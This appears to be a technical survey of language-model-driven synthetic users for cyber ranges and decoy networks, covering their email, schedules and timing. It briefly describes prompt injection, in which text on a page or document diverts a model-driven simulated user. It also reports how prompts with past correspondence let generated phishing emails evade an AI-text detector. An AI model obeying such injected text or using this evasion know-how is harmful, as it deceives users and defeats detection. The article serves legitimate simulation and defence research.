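GHOSTS ran scripted users for years before Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (CMU SEI) connected language models to it. It consists of a central server and a client program on each simulated user's machine. In the overview of CMU SEI's *GHOSTS NPC Framework*, the client follows a timeline, a list of tasks with their types, start times and durations. Each type of task has a handler, the code that performs it in a particular program. For the accountant, a browser handler would open the news site and an email handler would send the reply. The server collects information about what each client has done and can give it new tasks, according to the university's wiki for the project.

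In 2018, GHOSTS offered only a few actions: browsing the web, running terminal commands, handling email, and creating office documents. A simulated user could also wait for a set time or for a network event. CMU SEI's *GHOSTS NPC Framework*, in the code repository, describes version 9, which has more than 27 handlers in its Windows client and more than 38 in a client that also runs on Linux and macOS. CMU SEI recommends the Windows client when participants can see the desktop, because it controls real browsers and Office programs. A "Lite" client generates network traffic without opening real programs, similar to the shortcut that Updyke and colleagues rejected, and can simulate hundreds of users on a single host.

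Many people still run GHOSTS without a language model. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026), for example, describes a simulated factory with five scripted roles, including an engineering user and two employees whom the attacker targets. The script also specifies the emails between them.

CMU SEI first offered language models to GHOSTS users through a separate service, Shadows. Its *Setting Up Shadows*, from October 2024, lists seven kinds of request. One is for a simulated user's next action, and the others are for chat messages, social media posts, or material for spreadsheets, images, lessons and web pages. Each kind has its own model configuration on a local server, so the range needs no outside connection. The separate configurations make consistency harder. If one model chooses "update the travel budget" and another fills in the spreadsheet, the calling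 program has to include the trip details in the second model's prompt.

The sample settings in CMU SEI's *Running Animator Animations* include a mode named FullAutonomy, which uses a model to choose activities for up to 10,000 steps. A separate setting sends the resulting timelines to the GHOSTS server. Both are off in the sample. If an operator turned on only FullAutonomy, the model would choose activities but no machine would carry them out.

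Ranger has since replaced Shadows. In an example from CMU SEI's *Meet Ranger*, an instructor asks in plain language for a phishing campaign to start once the trainees have reset the firewall. Ranger prompts the instructor to clarify anything unclear, proposes a course of action and launches the activity through GHOSTS. Here the model directs the exercise instead of simulating one employee. CMU SEI promises that a few lines of conversation will replace hours of writing YAML, but gives no figures on how often Ranger's plans work. Version 9 also includes n8n, a workflow automation tool, and CMU SEI supplies ready-made workflows for chat and full autonomy.

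### Planning a whole day from the menu

A model can also choose a full day's activities in one call. In *Measuring the Effect of Induced Persona on Agenda Creation in Language-based Agents*, Newsham, Hyland and Prince (2024) describe SANDMAN, a Lancaster University system for deceiving intruders. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, a list of 16 activities and asked it for a schedule. For each activity, SANDMAN has a "channel" that operates a real program. The web channel types addresses into Firefox and scrolls through pages. The Word channel gets text from another model call and types it at human speed, sometimes with mistakes.

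Activities near the top of the list in the prompt tended to be scheduled early in the day. Newsham and colleagues added a general instruction to the prompt and shuffled the list each time, which weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it. Over 500 schedules, the correlation between an activity's place in the list and its place in the day still ranged from 0.24 for lunch to 0.71 for exercise. An employee might therefore exercise in the morning only because "exercise" was the second item in the prompt.

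In the same schedules, the model also used the menu as a checklist, including each of the 16 activities about once a day on average (between 0.89 and 1.06 times). That is plausible for lunch but not for email, which office workers usually open many times a day. The average durations add up to a day of roughly 14 hours. A newer model would probably plan better, but *Inducing Personality in LLM-Based Honeypot Agents* (2025), a later version of the paper, still uses GPT-3.5-Turbo.

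After the planning call, SANDMAN works through the schedule in order and cannot revise it. Its simulated users also do not interact with one another. The accountant could therefore write an email at the scheduled time, but not in response to a question Anna had just asked. Newsham and colleagues list both as limitations, and they had not yet tested SANDMAN on human observers.

### Choosing every click

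A browser agent or computer-use agent doesn't need a separate handler for each task. It uses the same loop as other model-driven agents, but at each step the model receives a goal and the current screen, either as an image or as a list of the page's text, links and buttons. The model then returns a single action, such as clicking a link or typing a word. The accountant could therefore close a cookie banner, give up on an article behind a paywall and see that Anna has sent a second message.

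An agent driven by a language model can use the same automation software as a playbook. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) examines six such agents. One of them, Crawl4AI, controls the Chromium browser through Playwright, which also runs the playbooks in the Austrian thesis. Agents and playbooks can therefore leave some of the same automation traces, a problem discussed in a later section.

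Some systems separate the decision to visit a page from operating the browser. *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2025) uses several cooperating agents for these jobs, and reports that this costs a third to a fifth as much as collecting browsing data from people. A script would be cheaper than either method.

*User behavior simulation with large language models for security evaluation* (Moser, 2026) compared an agent with human participants on the same troubleshooting scenarios. The agent plays a system administrator and can use a browser, edit files and run commands. It follows ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool, and it decides for itself when the task is complete. Moser trained classifiers to tell the agent's logs from the participants' logs.

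The best macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for human and AI logs) were 0.71 for audit logs, 0.70 for application logs and 0.72 for general system messages. Guessing would score about 0.5 if both kinds of log were equally common. A support vector machine did as well as deep learning. A check with randomly reassigned labels confirmed that the classifiers had found real differences. The human and AI logs differed in timing, choice of commands and mix of events.

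Moser takes the scores as a sign that the logs already have a non-trivial level of realism. This is a fair reading for single samples, but a detector in a range can watch the same user for days. If a classifier is right 70% of the time on each sample and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 samples is right about 98% of the time. Errors about the same agent are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real gain would be smaller. Troubleshooting also suits an agent because it has a clear goal, which much of an office worker's day lacks.

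The model's response time also limits this arrangement. If the model needs five seconds for each action, the synthetic user pauses as long before closing a window as before choosing which article to read. Errors can also accumulate. In Chimera, for example, the employees that DeepSeek simulated kept refining a document late into the evening.

Text on the screen creates another risk because it becomes part of the model's input. An intruder who controls a web page or shared document could add instructions that divert the simulated user from its task. Newsham and colleagues warn more generally that contact with a digital environment could take such agents outside their intended scope. A menu of actions limits the damage, since a diverted user can still do only what the handlers allow, but it does not prevent invalid requests. Chimera's agents had a fixed set of tools, and most of their failed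 tasks came from using them incorrectly.

### Driving a machine from outside

A GHOSTS client runs on the machine of the user it simulates, where an intruder might find it. The Airbus simulator by Dey and colleagues can avoid this because its controlling program runs outside the machine. It receives the screen image and sends back only mouse and keyboard input. For a virtual machine, it can use a remote-display connection. For a physical one, Dey and colleagues suggest capturing the video output and sending the input over USB.

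A scenario specifies a simple action, such as opening the browser or sending an email. A middle layer adapts the action to the software on the machine, since Outlook and Thunderbird have different buttons. The lowest layer then moves the mouse and presses the keys.

To find a button, the program first searches the screen image for a stored picture of it. This is fast, but small changes in colour or resolution can make it fail. The program then picks out the shapes on the screen and applies simple rules, such as that icons are roughly square and buttons are usually wider than they are high. Statistical models discard the false matches and classify the rest. Text recognition handles menus, file names and links. Dey and colleagues chose these methods over a heavier image-recognition network because each check had to take no longer than a human takes to react.

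Dey and colleagues' program and a computer-use agent can both work from an image of the screen, but the program uses the image only to find its target. The scenario has already determined what to do next. When an unfamiliar cookie notice appears, a person has to record a new action for it, which takes a few minutes. A computer-use agent could read the notice and close it without help, but it would need to call a large model for every step, including the routine ones.

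Dey and colleagues argue from the external program's design that neither an attacker nor a monitoring tool can detect it, but they report no test with attackers. Builders of model-driven users could still use the method by having a language model choose each action and the external program carry it out, without installing anything on the machine. The program also makes small random mouse movements during long calculations, as a person's resting hand might, and these would partly cover the pauses while the model responds.

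### Counting the calls

A simple illustration shows how quickly the number of model calls grows. Suppose a range has 200 simulated users who work eight hours a day, and the program asks a model for each user's next activity every five minutes:

200 users × 12 calls an hour × 8 hours = 19,200 calls a day.

With one planning call per user, as in SANDMAN, the total is 200 calls a day, or 96 times fewer. If each call contains 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), that is 0.4 million tokens a day instead of 38.4 million. If the model chooses every click as well as every activity, and each activity takes ten clicks, the total rises to 192,000 calls a day. These figures exclude the calls that write emails and documents.

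The model also has to answer calls fast enough to keep up. Spread evenly over an eight-hour day, 19,200 calls arrive one every 1.5 seconds, so if each answer takes ten seconds, the server has to handle about seven calls at once. But office work is uneven. If all 200 users log in at nine o'clock, a server that handles seven calls at a time needs almost five minutes to answer everyone, and by then the next round of calls is due. The operator can buy more capacity or stagger the logins, which also looks more natural.

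The table compares the three arrangements, using the numbers of calls from this illustration.

| | Playbook | Menu | Every click |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | A description of the behaviour | A persona, recent events and a list of activities | A goal and the current screen or page |
| What the model returns | A complete script | The next activity or a day's schedule | One click, text entry or command |
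| Calls for 200 users | 200 in total, if each user keeps one playbook | 200 to 19,200 a day | 192,000 a day |
| Waiting for the model | None during the exercise | Once a day or between activities | Before every action |
| Typical failure | Stops or carries on regardless when something changes | Implausible choices, or no handler for an unusual task | Unnatural pauses, endless loops, diversion by text on the screen |

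A range can also mix the arrangements. An intruder who has taken over one desktop can watch that user's screen, but may see little more of the other 199 users than their network traffic and messages. In the illustration, having the model choose every click for five users and write one daily plan for each of the others would take 4,995 calls a day, about a quarter of the 19,200. But the intruder chooses which desktop to take over, so the operator would have to either guess which machines will attract attention or switch a user to click-by-click control after the break-in, which could arouse suspicion by suddenly changing the user's habits.

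## Writing the email and documents

A synthetic user's messages have to make sense, and its replies have to fit their threads. Facts such as a delivery date have to agree across mailboxes, calendars and files, and different employees have to write differently. A reader can spot a nonsensical message or an unsuitable reply in a single thread, but has to compare many messages to notice contradictory facts or employees who all write alike. The builder may never make that comparison, but an intruder with a copy of the mail server easily can.

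### Text from a tone and a topic

In 2021, Dey and colleagues retrained GPT-2 to write email. They began with a graph of the simulated company, which records each employee's projects and working groups, and whether two people are friends, manager and subordinate, or supplier and client. These relationships affect the tone of the emails, since friends are more likely to write informally.

The text model receives the tone and topic as a prefix and continues from there. Each training email had keywords, a polarity (positive, negative or neutral) and a formal or informal label. These inputs contain very few facts. They might specify that an email should be formal and concern a delivery, but not when the delivery is due or what the recipient wrote yesterday. Dey and colleagues did not yet cover coordination between users, including replies to email.

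The only check they describe on the text is a person's judgement. Since only about a fifth of the results were usable, an operator could generate several candidates from the same input and choose one. If each candidate independently has a 20% chance of being usable, ten candidates will include at least one usable email 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Without an operator to choose, all five emails in a thread would be usable only about once in 3,000 attempts (0.2⁵).

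### Giving the model shared facts

Current models write readable email almost every time, so the main difficulty is now getting the facts right. The prompt therefore usually includes an organisation profile for names and roles, a project timeline for events, and the earlier messages in the thread.

*WinSyn* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that invents a company and its work before writing any email. The emails are used to test software that answers questions about them. The system starts with a short narrative, such as a blog post or a set of release notes. A language model expands this into a company of 20 to 25 people, then into five to ten large projects, and then into five to ten tasks per project. For every task and working day, the model writes a diary entry with each person's activities, the obstacles and their solutions. The emails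 then add detail to the diary.

This hierarchy also keeps the prompts short. To write about one task, the model needs only that task, the larger piece of work it belongs to and the tasks it depends on.

Sutradhar and colleagues plan the whole plot in advance, a method they compare to a novelist's. They decided against letting agents with goals interact freely, which is closer to Chimera's approach, because such agents go off on tangents and are hard to keep coherent. The drawback for a range or a decoy is that planning everything in advance leaves no agent to answer a new email.

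Planning does not remove all errors, so ordinary code and a language model check the result of each stage, and the model revises it until it passes or the attempts run out. Sutradhar and colleagues found these checks essential because even the best models still made mistakes when given extensively refined instructions. One typical mistake is a "future leak", in which a description mentions something that has not happened yet.

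### A date that contradicts an attachment

Suppose Anna works in purchasing, Ben in the warehouse and Carla in sales. Order 4471, for 40 monitors, is due on Tuesday 12 May 2026. On Monday morning Anna forwards a notice from the supplier and writes that the monitors will be "about a week late, details attached". The attachment gives the new date as Thursday 21 May. Ben replies that he will move the unloading crew. Carla then writes that she has told the customer to expect the monitors on Tuesday 19 May.

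The model could easily make this mistake if Carla's prompt contained the thread but not the text of the attachment, because a week after 12 May is 19 May. Most checks would miss it:

| Check on Carla's email | Result |
|---|---|
| The message is clear and grammatical | Pass |
| It fits Anna's "about a week late" | Pass |
| 19 May is a Tuesday and later than the email itself | Pass |
| The date matches the stored delivery date for order 4471 | Fail: the stored date is 21 May |

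The last check needs a record of facts kept outside the emails. A model can extract each date in the new message and what it refers to, in a fixed format, and ordinary code can then compare the result with the record. The extraction can go wrong, especially with phrases such as "next Thursday", whose meaning depends on when the sender wrote them. A model given both the email and the attachment might also notice the contradiction, but it could miss it.

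The record must also include when each fact became known. If the supplier postpones the delivery again on 14 May, this time to 27 May, an email from 12 May should still give the old date, because giving 27 May would be a future leak.

### Keeping the facts in ordinary code

If Carla's email goes uncorrected into the prompt for the next document, the invoice and the warehouse schedule may also give 19 May. Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge*, compared two ways of generating company documents and found this pattern when each document served as input for the next. The model passed on invented facts instead of correcting them. Agreement between documents is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since they may all repeat the same error.

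OrgForge avoids the chain by keeping the facts in a Python program. The model can propose events, but the program decides whether to accept them and adds the relevant facts to each document's prompt. In a small test of ten incidents, OrgForge's text scored 0.46 higher than the chained text on agreement with the recorded facts. Flynt also reports a fidelity score of 0.9962 for the system, as evidence that the model nearly always includes the facts it receives. However, a model that includes the supplied facts can still invent others, such as the name of a courier.

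The design also does more to keep the event log correct than to keep the documents correct. When a simulated engineer reviews a colleague's code, for example, the program takes the verdict from a field separate from the written review. If the written review is favourable but the field requests changes, the program requests changes. The log stays correct and later documents don't inherit the error, but the favourable review remains in the files. A researcher who has the log can work around this, but an intruder sees only the files.

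Each simulated employee has a separate clock. Before an exchange, the program sets the clocks of everyone involved to the latest time among them, so that Ben cannot answer Anna's email before she sends it. The planning prompts also specify that the company existed for years before the first simulated day, because the model could otherwise write as though everyone were just setting up the business.

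Facts in the emails also have to appear outside the mailbox. *EmailBench* (2026), a test for email assistants, includes 15 calendar events, 15 contact records and 10 to-do items that match its synthetic messages. Its names, roles and addresses come from the Enron corpus, a set of about 500,000 emails from 150 of the energy company's employees, which a US regulator published while investigating the company. Such names are suitable for testing an assistant, but an intruder who looked one up would expose the decoy.

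### Searches and notes on a disk image

Teachers of digital forensics face the same consistency problem. Their students search copies of a suspect's disk, where the evidence has to lie among traces of ordinary use. In one earlier exercise, students noticed that a simulated user had run Ubuntu Linux before its first release. A record of the scenario's facts would not have caught this error, because it contradicted a fact outside the scenario.

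*Re-imagen* (Voigt, Freiling and Hargreaves, 2024) used GPT-4o to write a persona, a schedule for that persona, and a script of activities on one computer. The instructor could correct the script before software outside the virtual machine carried it out. The model supplied search terms but no web addresses, since it might have invented them.

One persona was Maximilian, an accountant in Berlin interested in photography and cycling. Over three days, the script gave him 33 searches in nine sessions, on subjects such as camera settings and cycling routes. It left his private computer off during working hours on Friday. The other persona was Catherine, a chef in Vienna, who made nine searches and wrote two documents in one evening. She looked up how to organise a cooking workshop and then wrote a seven-step outline for one.

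The automatic checks covered only basics, such as whether the timestamps were in order and whether all activity happened while the computer was on. Voigt and colleagues judged coherence by reading the scripts themselves, which they expected to become cumbersome for longer scripts. Two short scripts are easy to keep coherent, particularly when they involve one person and no email, and the model has just written the persona.

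Counting the traces on a disk image does not replace reading them. Voigt and colleagues counted the files and logged events on eight disk images from their own teaching and found no useful pattern that separated the handmade images from the automated ones. *Addressing the dataset gap problem* (2026) continues this line of work, using a language model to write the configuration files for an existing forensic data generator.

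Real documents contain slips too. The appendix of *Re-imagen* dates Catherine's script 2 June in the heading but 1 June in the entries below it. A decoy without contradictions would therefore also be unusual. Sutradhar and colleagues allow a later document to contradict an earlier one if the documents record and explain the change. Under that rule, Carla's wrong date could stay in the mailbox if Ben wrote back to correct it.

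### Three sample emails

Yu and colleagues, who built Chimera, print one email from each of the three datasets they compared. They describe the content of CERT, the older synthetic dataset, as mostly meaningless combinations of words. But their CERT sample, though nobody would send it at work, consists largely of grammatical sentences about the ballet *Sylvia*. It jumps from the plot to the date of the piano arrangement, to a critic's opinion and back to the plot, as one would expect from a generator that draws whole sentences from an encyclopedia.

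The TWOS sample, from the student competition, is about 70 words long. Codes mask the names and times, but the rest is clearly human writing. It has an awkward sentence about swapping team members and ends with a line in capitals and six exclamation marks.

Chimera's sample is a reply of about 120 words from Sofia Patel, a DevOps engineer, to Gabriel about the schedule for new compliance software. It is the only one of the three samples that reads like office correspondence. It announces an updated timeline but, at least as printed, gives no dates. Instead, it has two bullet points, each with a label, a general difficulty, one remedy and a second remedy introduced by "also". It closes with an offer to answer questions. Text this vague is unlikely to contradict an attachment because it states almost no checkable facts.

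One email is not enough evidence that all of Chimera's mail is long and polite. If the rest is too, the personas may be part of the reason, since the one for Kenny, the lead programmer, specifies a "polite tone".

### Matching generated email to real authors

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared generated email with real email on a larger scale. The study simulated 149 Enron employees and 1,104 participants in the mailing lists of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. GPT-5 wrote a persona for each person from their real emails. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new messages, with the person's recent correspondence in the prompt.

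Miao and colleagues removed subject lines and signatures, then measured how similar each simulated person's text was to every real person's. The table shows how often the person being simulated was the closest match, or among the five closest.

| Measure of similarity | Enron, closest | Enron, top five | IETF, closest | IETF, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive words (TF-IDF) | 35% | 51% | 60% | 77% |
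| Shared vocabulary (Jaccard) | 29% | 43% | 51% | 61% |
| Meaning (OpenAI embeddings) | 34% | 68% | 42% | 74% |

With 149 candidates, a random guess would be right 0.7% of the time, so the generated emails clearly resemble those of the people they imitate. Miao and colleagues conclude that the agents reproduce individual writing styles, but the subject matter could explain much of the result. A simulated gas trader writes about gas contracts because the prompt is full of them, and this raises the scores on all three measures even if every trader sounds alike. Comparing people who work on the same project would better separate style from subject. It would also help to know how often a person's own later emails match their earlier ones.

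The test also does not measure whether the emails could pass as human-written. The method needs real correspondence to imitate, which a fictional company doesn't have. The company's builder would have to invent sample emails for each employee, or borrow real ones and risk exposing private messages to an intruder.

### Signs that appear in bulk

Sofia Patel's email would attract no attention by itself, but a mailbox in which every message ends with an offer to answer questions would look wrong after ten messages. If half the emails in a real office ended that way, the chance of ten randomly chosen emails all doing so would be about one in a thousand.

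Sutradhar and colleagues list other features that should match real correspondence, including word counts, sentence lengths and the range of tones. Real mailboxes also contain unanswered messages and two-word replies such as "sounds good". WinSyn does not explicitly reproduce these features, and Sutradhar and colleagues did not compare its output with real email. The volume is too low for a decoy, because the four datasets contain only 601 emails for 94 employees, or about six per person over a project of more than three months. All the model calls share one system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each request) to keep the style consistent, but a decoy company needs more variety.

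Shared instructions can make descriptions of different people sound alike. In *Re-imagen*, the summaries of Maximilian and Catherine both begin with name, age, job and city, followed by sentences starting "Originally from" and "With a background", and later mention computer skills. Both people cook fusion food, although one is an accountant and the other a chef. These are only two personas, but if 20 employees of a company were described this way, the pattern would be recognisable even before they sent any emails. The problem may get worse with volume. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service conversations, cites other research finding that diversity becomes harder to maintain as synthetic datasets get larger.

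Asking a model for variety can introduce a new pattern. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) describes a dataset for testing email filters in which a model wrote six variants of each of 3,300 emails. The prompts asked for 4 to 8, 10 to 16 or 25 to 40 sentences. If the model followed them, the lengths of the 19,800 variants fall into three separate groups, with none under four sentences or between 17 and 24. Lengths drawn at random from a real mailbox would not have these gaps. The variants also keep each email's purpose, so a decoy that used them all along with the originals would contain seven versions of every message.

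OrgForge varies the model's instructions through a "voice card" based on the employee's persona, current stress and type of conversation. A stress level above 80 produces the instruction "visibly stressed and terse", and hobbies appear only in small talk. This should make one person's emails vary from day to day and differ from a colleague's. However, Flynt's main results concern factual accuracy and don't show whether readers can tell the employees apart.

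The best evidence that prompts matter comes from a phishing test by Miao and colleagues. They used Glimpse, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, to check about 100 generated phishing emails per setting. Glimpse flagged 44% of the emails when the prompt contained no past correspondence and about 6% when it did. The AUC, which is the probability that a random phishing email gets a higher score than a random harmless one, fell from 0.736 to 0.513, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The AUC is hard to interpret because the harmless emails may also have been generated, but this doesn't affect the drop from 44% to 6%. Examples of real correspondence can therefore help generated emails evade one detector that judges each message separately. A detector that compared hundreds of messages from the same mailbox might still find repeated structures.

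Using several models should vary the writing further, but there is little evidence on how much. Yu and colleagues compared the number of messages from three models, but not the wording. In a company of 20 split evenly among three models, six or seven employees would still share each model's habits. The operator would also have to keep each employee on one model, or that employee's style could change in the middle of a thread.

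## When synthetic users act and whom they write to

A mail server stores the sender, recipients and time of every message along with its text, so an intruder or a detector can examine a company's correspondence without reading the messages. The log would look wrong if an invented company's staff sent emails only at 9:00, 12:00 and 15:00, answered everything they received, and were as busy on Sunday as on Monday, even if each email was well written.

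Miao and colleagues simulated Enron and the IETF mainly to look for this kind of fault, by comparing the simulated networks with the real archives. The agents run on GPT-4o-mini, released in July 2024. When the program activates an agent, it supplies any unread mail, and the agent can reply, start a new thread or do nothing. A standard run covers eight days, and the results are averages over four runs with different start dates.

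### Describing an office by its mail log

The table shows four properties of the two real archives.

| Property | Enron | IETF |
|---|---|---|
| Daily rhythm (correlation between hourly email counts 24 hours apart) | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Share of email sent at weekends | 7% | 27% |
| Burstiness of the gaps between emails | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Reciprocity (share of links that run both ways) | 0.30 | 0.28 |

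Burstiness compares the average gap between a person's messages, *m*, with the standard deviation of the gaps, *s*:

*B* = (*s* − *m*) ÷ (*s* + *m*).

The burstiness parameter is −1 for perfectly regular messages, about 0 for messages sent at random times, and close to 1 when short bursts of messages are separated by long gaps. For example, four gaps of 60 minutes give −1, while three gaps of 5 minutes and one of 225 minutes have the same average but give 0.23.

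A link runs from Anna to Ben if she has emailed him, and the link is reciprocal if he has also emailed her. Only 30% of the links in the Enron emails are reciprocal, so a simulated office where everyone answers everyone would be unrealistic.

Miao and colleagues also measured reply patterns. They sorted pairs of related messages sent within two or eight hours of each other into six types. For example, Anna may write to Ben and get a reply, write to him twice, or write to him before he writes to Carla. They sorted groups of three messages sent within one or two days into five types, including a question, an answer and a further question. Each type should appear about as often in the simulation as in the archive. They also measured how many people each employee corresponds with in a day and whether the ten best-connected employees are the same as in the archive.

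In the comparisons below, the figures are errors, meaning differences from the real archive, and 0 is a perfect match.

### Conversations that die out

Miao and colleagues first woke all agents every three hours and varied how much the prompt contained. As a baseline, they randomly rewired the real network, keeping each person's number of links but shuffling the times.

| Errors on Enron | Daily rhythm | Weekend drop | Three-message patterns (24 hours) | Number of correspondents | Reciprocity |
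|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, no language model | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 2.42 | 0.17 |
| Basic role, one day of past email | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 1.80 | 0.28 |
| 32 days of past email | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 1.18 | 0.44 |
| 32 days of past email and a detailed persona | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 1.10 | 0.44 |

The additional context improved the number of correspondents and the three-message patterns, but it barely improved the daily rhythm and made reciprocity much worse than in the random network. Detailed personas, which builders of synthetic users often spend the most effort on, had no effect on the daily rhythm or reciprocity. Histories much longer than a month added little.

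Newer models have a similar difficulty with long histories. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 11 models predict what 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou would do next. Including a user's own history helped, raising the F1 score from 0.12 to 0.26 for one model. But extending the input from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens did not consistently improve the predictions.

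Miao and colleagues found that the number of messages collapsed during the run. The agents answered mail but rarely started new threads, so they had little to write about once the existing threads ended. Real employees write because something has happened outside the mailbox, such as a meeting or a late delivery, but agents with access only to their mailbox have no such events to write about.

Other simulators avoid the collapse by giving agents a task or a feed of new content. Chimera, for instance, gives its agents a company goal and weekly meetings, and they had the opposite problem of working too late. A task is a reasonable solution for a range, but it has to generate new work for as long as the exercise lasts.

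### Supplying something to write about

To keep the conversation going, Miao and colleagues turned about 10% of the accounts (about 15 of the 149 employees at Enron) into triggers, choosing them by how well connected they were. The program sends these accounts' real messages from the simulated week at the original times, without using a language model, and the other agents respond. The scores cover only the network among the other 90%, so the real messages do not directly improve them.

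This prevented the collapse, and 5% to 10% of accounts was enough. With many more triggers, the timing got worse, probably because so many messages came from outside that the agents formed fewer reply chains of their own.

A fictional company has no real messages to send, so Miao and colleagues suggest inventing events such as a policy change, but they did not test this. Flynt's OrgForge, the document generator in which ordinary code keeps track of the facts, already works in a similar way. In its simulation, systems fail, engineers leave mid-project and customers run into trouble, and these events lead to messages. A customer writes only when the state of the simulation provides a reason.

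### Writing too much

With triggers in place, the agents wrote more than the real employees had. Miao and colleagues suspect that the training that makes chat models helpful also makes them too eager to respond, but they did not test this. Chen and colleagues observed the same tendency in newer models. The real users in their study took actions such as liking, sharing or buying in fewer than 10% of cases, and the models overestimated this engagement by 40 to 60%.

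But language models do not always reply too much. Moltbook is a social network whose members are all AI agents, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that 93.5% of comments in its first three and a half days received no reply. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) finds that replies there usually arrive within seconds or not at all, and that threads on Reddit, a human network, are much deeper. These findings suggest that how often agents reply depends heavily on when the software wakes them and what it shows them. They do not measure how well agents imitate office workers, since Moltbook's agents were not trying to do so.

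Moltbook also shows why a range builder should be careful about which measures to trust. As in human networks, a few members produced much of the activity, and any two members were about three links apart on average. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* points out that many kinds of network have these properties. Members' behaviour differed from human behaviour in small-scale patterns, such as who answered whom.

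### A clock that speeds up after each message

The fixed schedule contributes to the excess because each time the program wakes an agent, the agent gets another chance to write. Miao and colleagues compared this schedule with three alternatives.

In one system, the language model decides when to check the mailbox next. In another, the program counts how many emails the real employee sent in each hour of the day and draws wake-up times in those proportions. This gives a plausible working day, but each draw is independent, so an email at 10:05 does not make another at 10:10 more likely.

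The third alternative uses a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. For email, the general formula is

*λ*ᵢ(*t*) = *μ*ᵢ(*t*) + Σⱼ Σₖ *α*ᵢⱼ *β* e^(−*β*(*t* − *t*ⱼₖ)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *λ*ᵢ(*t*) is employee *i*'s rate of activity at time *t*, in messages per hour.
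- *μ*ᵢ(*t*) is the base rate, which applies when nobody has written recently. It has a separate value for each of the 168 hours of the week, so it can be high on Tuesday morning and almost zero on Sunday night.
- *t*ⱼₖ is the time of employee *j*'s *k*-th message. The two sums (Σ) run over all employees *j* and all their messages before *t*.
- *α*ᵢⱼ is the average number of further messages from employee *i* that one message from employee *j* directly causes.
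- *β* controls how quickly the effect of a message fades. A larger value means a shorter burst.
- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

Miao and colleagues simplified the model by setting *α*ᵢⱼ to zero whenever *i* and *j* are different people, so only an employee's own messages raise that employee's rate.

Suppose Anna has a constant base rate of 0.5 messages an hour, with *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 2 per hour, and has not written for some time. When she sends a message, her rate rises by *αβ* = 1.2, to 1.7 messages an hour. Half an hour later, if she has sent nothing else, it is

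0.5 + 1.2 × e^(−2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.94.

After two hours the rate is 0.52, almost back to normal. The extra rate added up over all later time equals *α*, so each message directly causes 0.6 more on average. Those messages cause others in turn, so a burst contains 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 messages on average, counting the first. Anna's long-run average is therefore 2.5 times her base rate, or 1.25 messages an hour. If *α* were 1 or more, the activity would keep growing.

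The program estimates the base rates and *α* from the person's past email, and takes *β* from the typical gap between messages. It then draws a time for the agent's next mailbox check. This time is a suggestion that the agent can change, and the agent may still decide not to write. The prompt repeatedly tells the agent not to send more email than the real owner did.

Because of the simplification, incoming mail doesn't make an agent check its inbox sooner. If Ben's next check is at three o'clock, an urgent question that Anna sends at one has to wait until then. The agent can answer sensibly then, but the process cannot reproduce an employee who reacts to each notification.

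### What better timing achieved

The table shows the errors on Enron for all four ways of choosing when an agent wakes.

| Wake-up method | Daily rhythm | Weekend drop | Three-message patterns (24 hours) | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Chosen by the language model | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Drawn from past hours of the day | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
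| Hawkes process | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The Hawkes process was best or equal best on every measure in the table. It also corrected much of the excess replying, cutting the reciprocity error to about a third of the fixed schedule's. The prompts were otherwise essentially the same, so the fixed schedule's poor results came largely from its timing rather than the model's judgement about individual messages.

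The third method had a weekend error of 0.98 because it recorded the hour of each past email but not the day of the week. The measure is the average number of emails on a weekend day divided by the average on a weekday. If 7% of Enron's email falls on weekends, the true ratio is about 0.19, so an error of 0.98 means the simulated weekends were at least as busy as the weekdays.

Better timing also cost less, because the program called the language model less often. An eight-day Enron run cost about $13 with the fixed schedule and $1.40 with the Hawkes process. For the larger IETF network, the cost fell from $28 to $3.50.

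In *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea by simulating 50 volunteers in Shenzhen for 60 days with GPT-5-mini. When every agent was prompted each daytime hour to decide whether to join a task, the median burstiness was −0.14, slightly more regular than random timing. When a Hawkes process set the timing of the prompts, the median rose to 0.37, with about 30 times fewer model calls. Replacing the language model's decisions with random choices left the burstiness almost unchanged at 0.39, so it came from the Hawkes process.

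The improvement is less impressive than these medians suggest. Only eight of the 50 agents in the main Hawkes run were active enough to classify, and four of them counted as bursty. Zhang and colleagues also chose some settings to make the clusters of activity distinct, so bursts were expected. The experiment is good evidence that a Hawkes process can add bursts to a model-driven simulation, but not that those bursts match the ones seen in real volunteers. The median for bursty volunteers was about 0.65.

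### How much the language model adds

Miao and colleagues also ran a Hawkes process without a language model to generate the network of senders, recipients and times directly. They gave it the same trigger messages as the combined system. This is the most important comparison in the study because it separates the language model's contribution from that of the Hawkes process.

| Error | Enron: Hawkes alone | Enron: combined | IETF: Hawkes alone | IETF: combined |
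|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rhythm | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Weekend drop | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Burstiness | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
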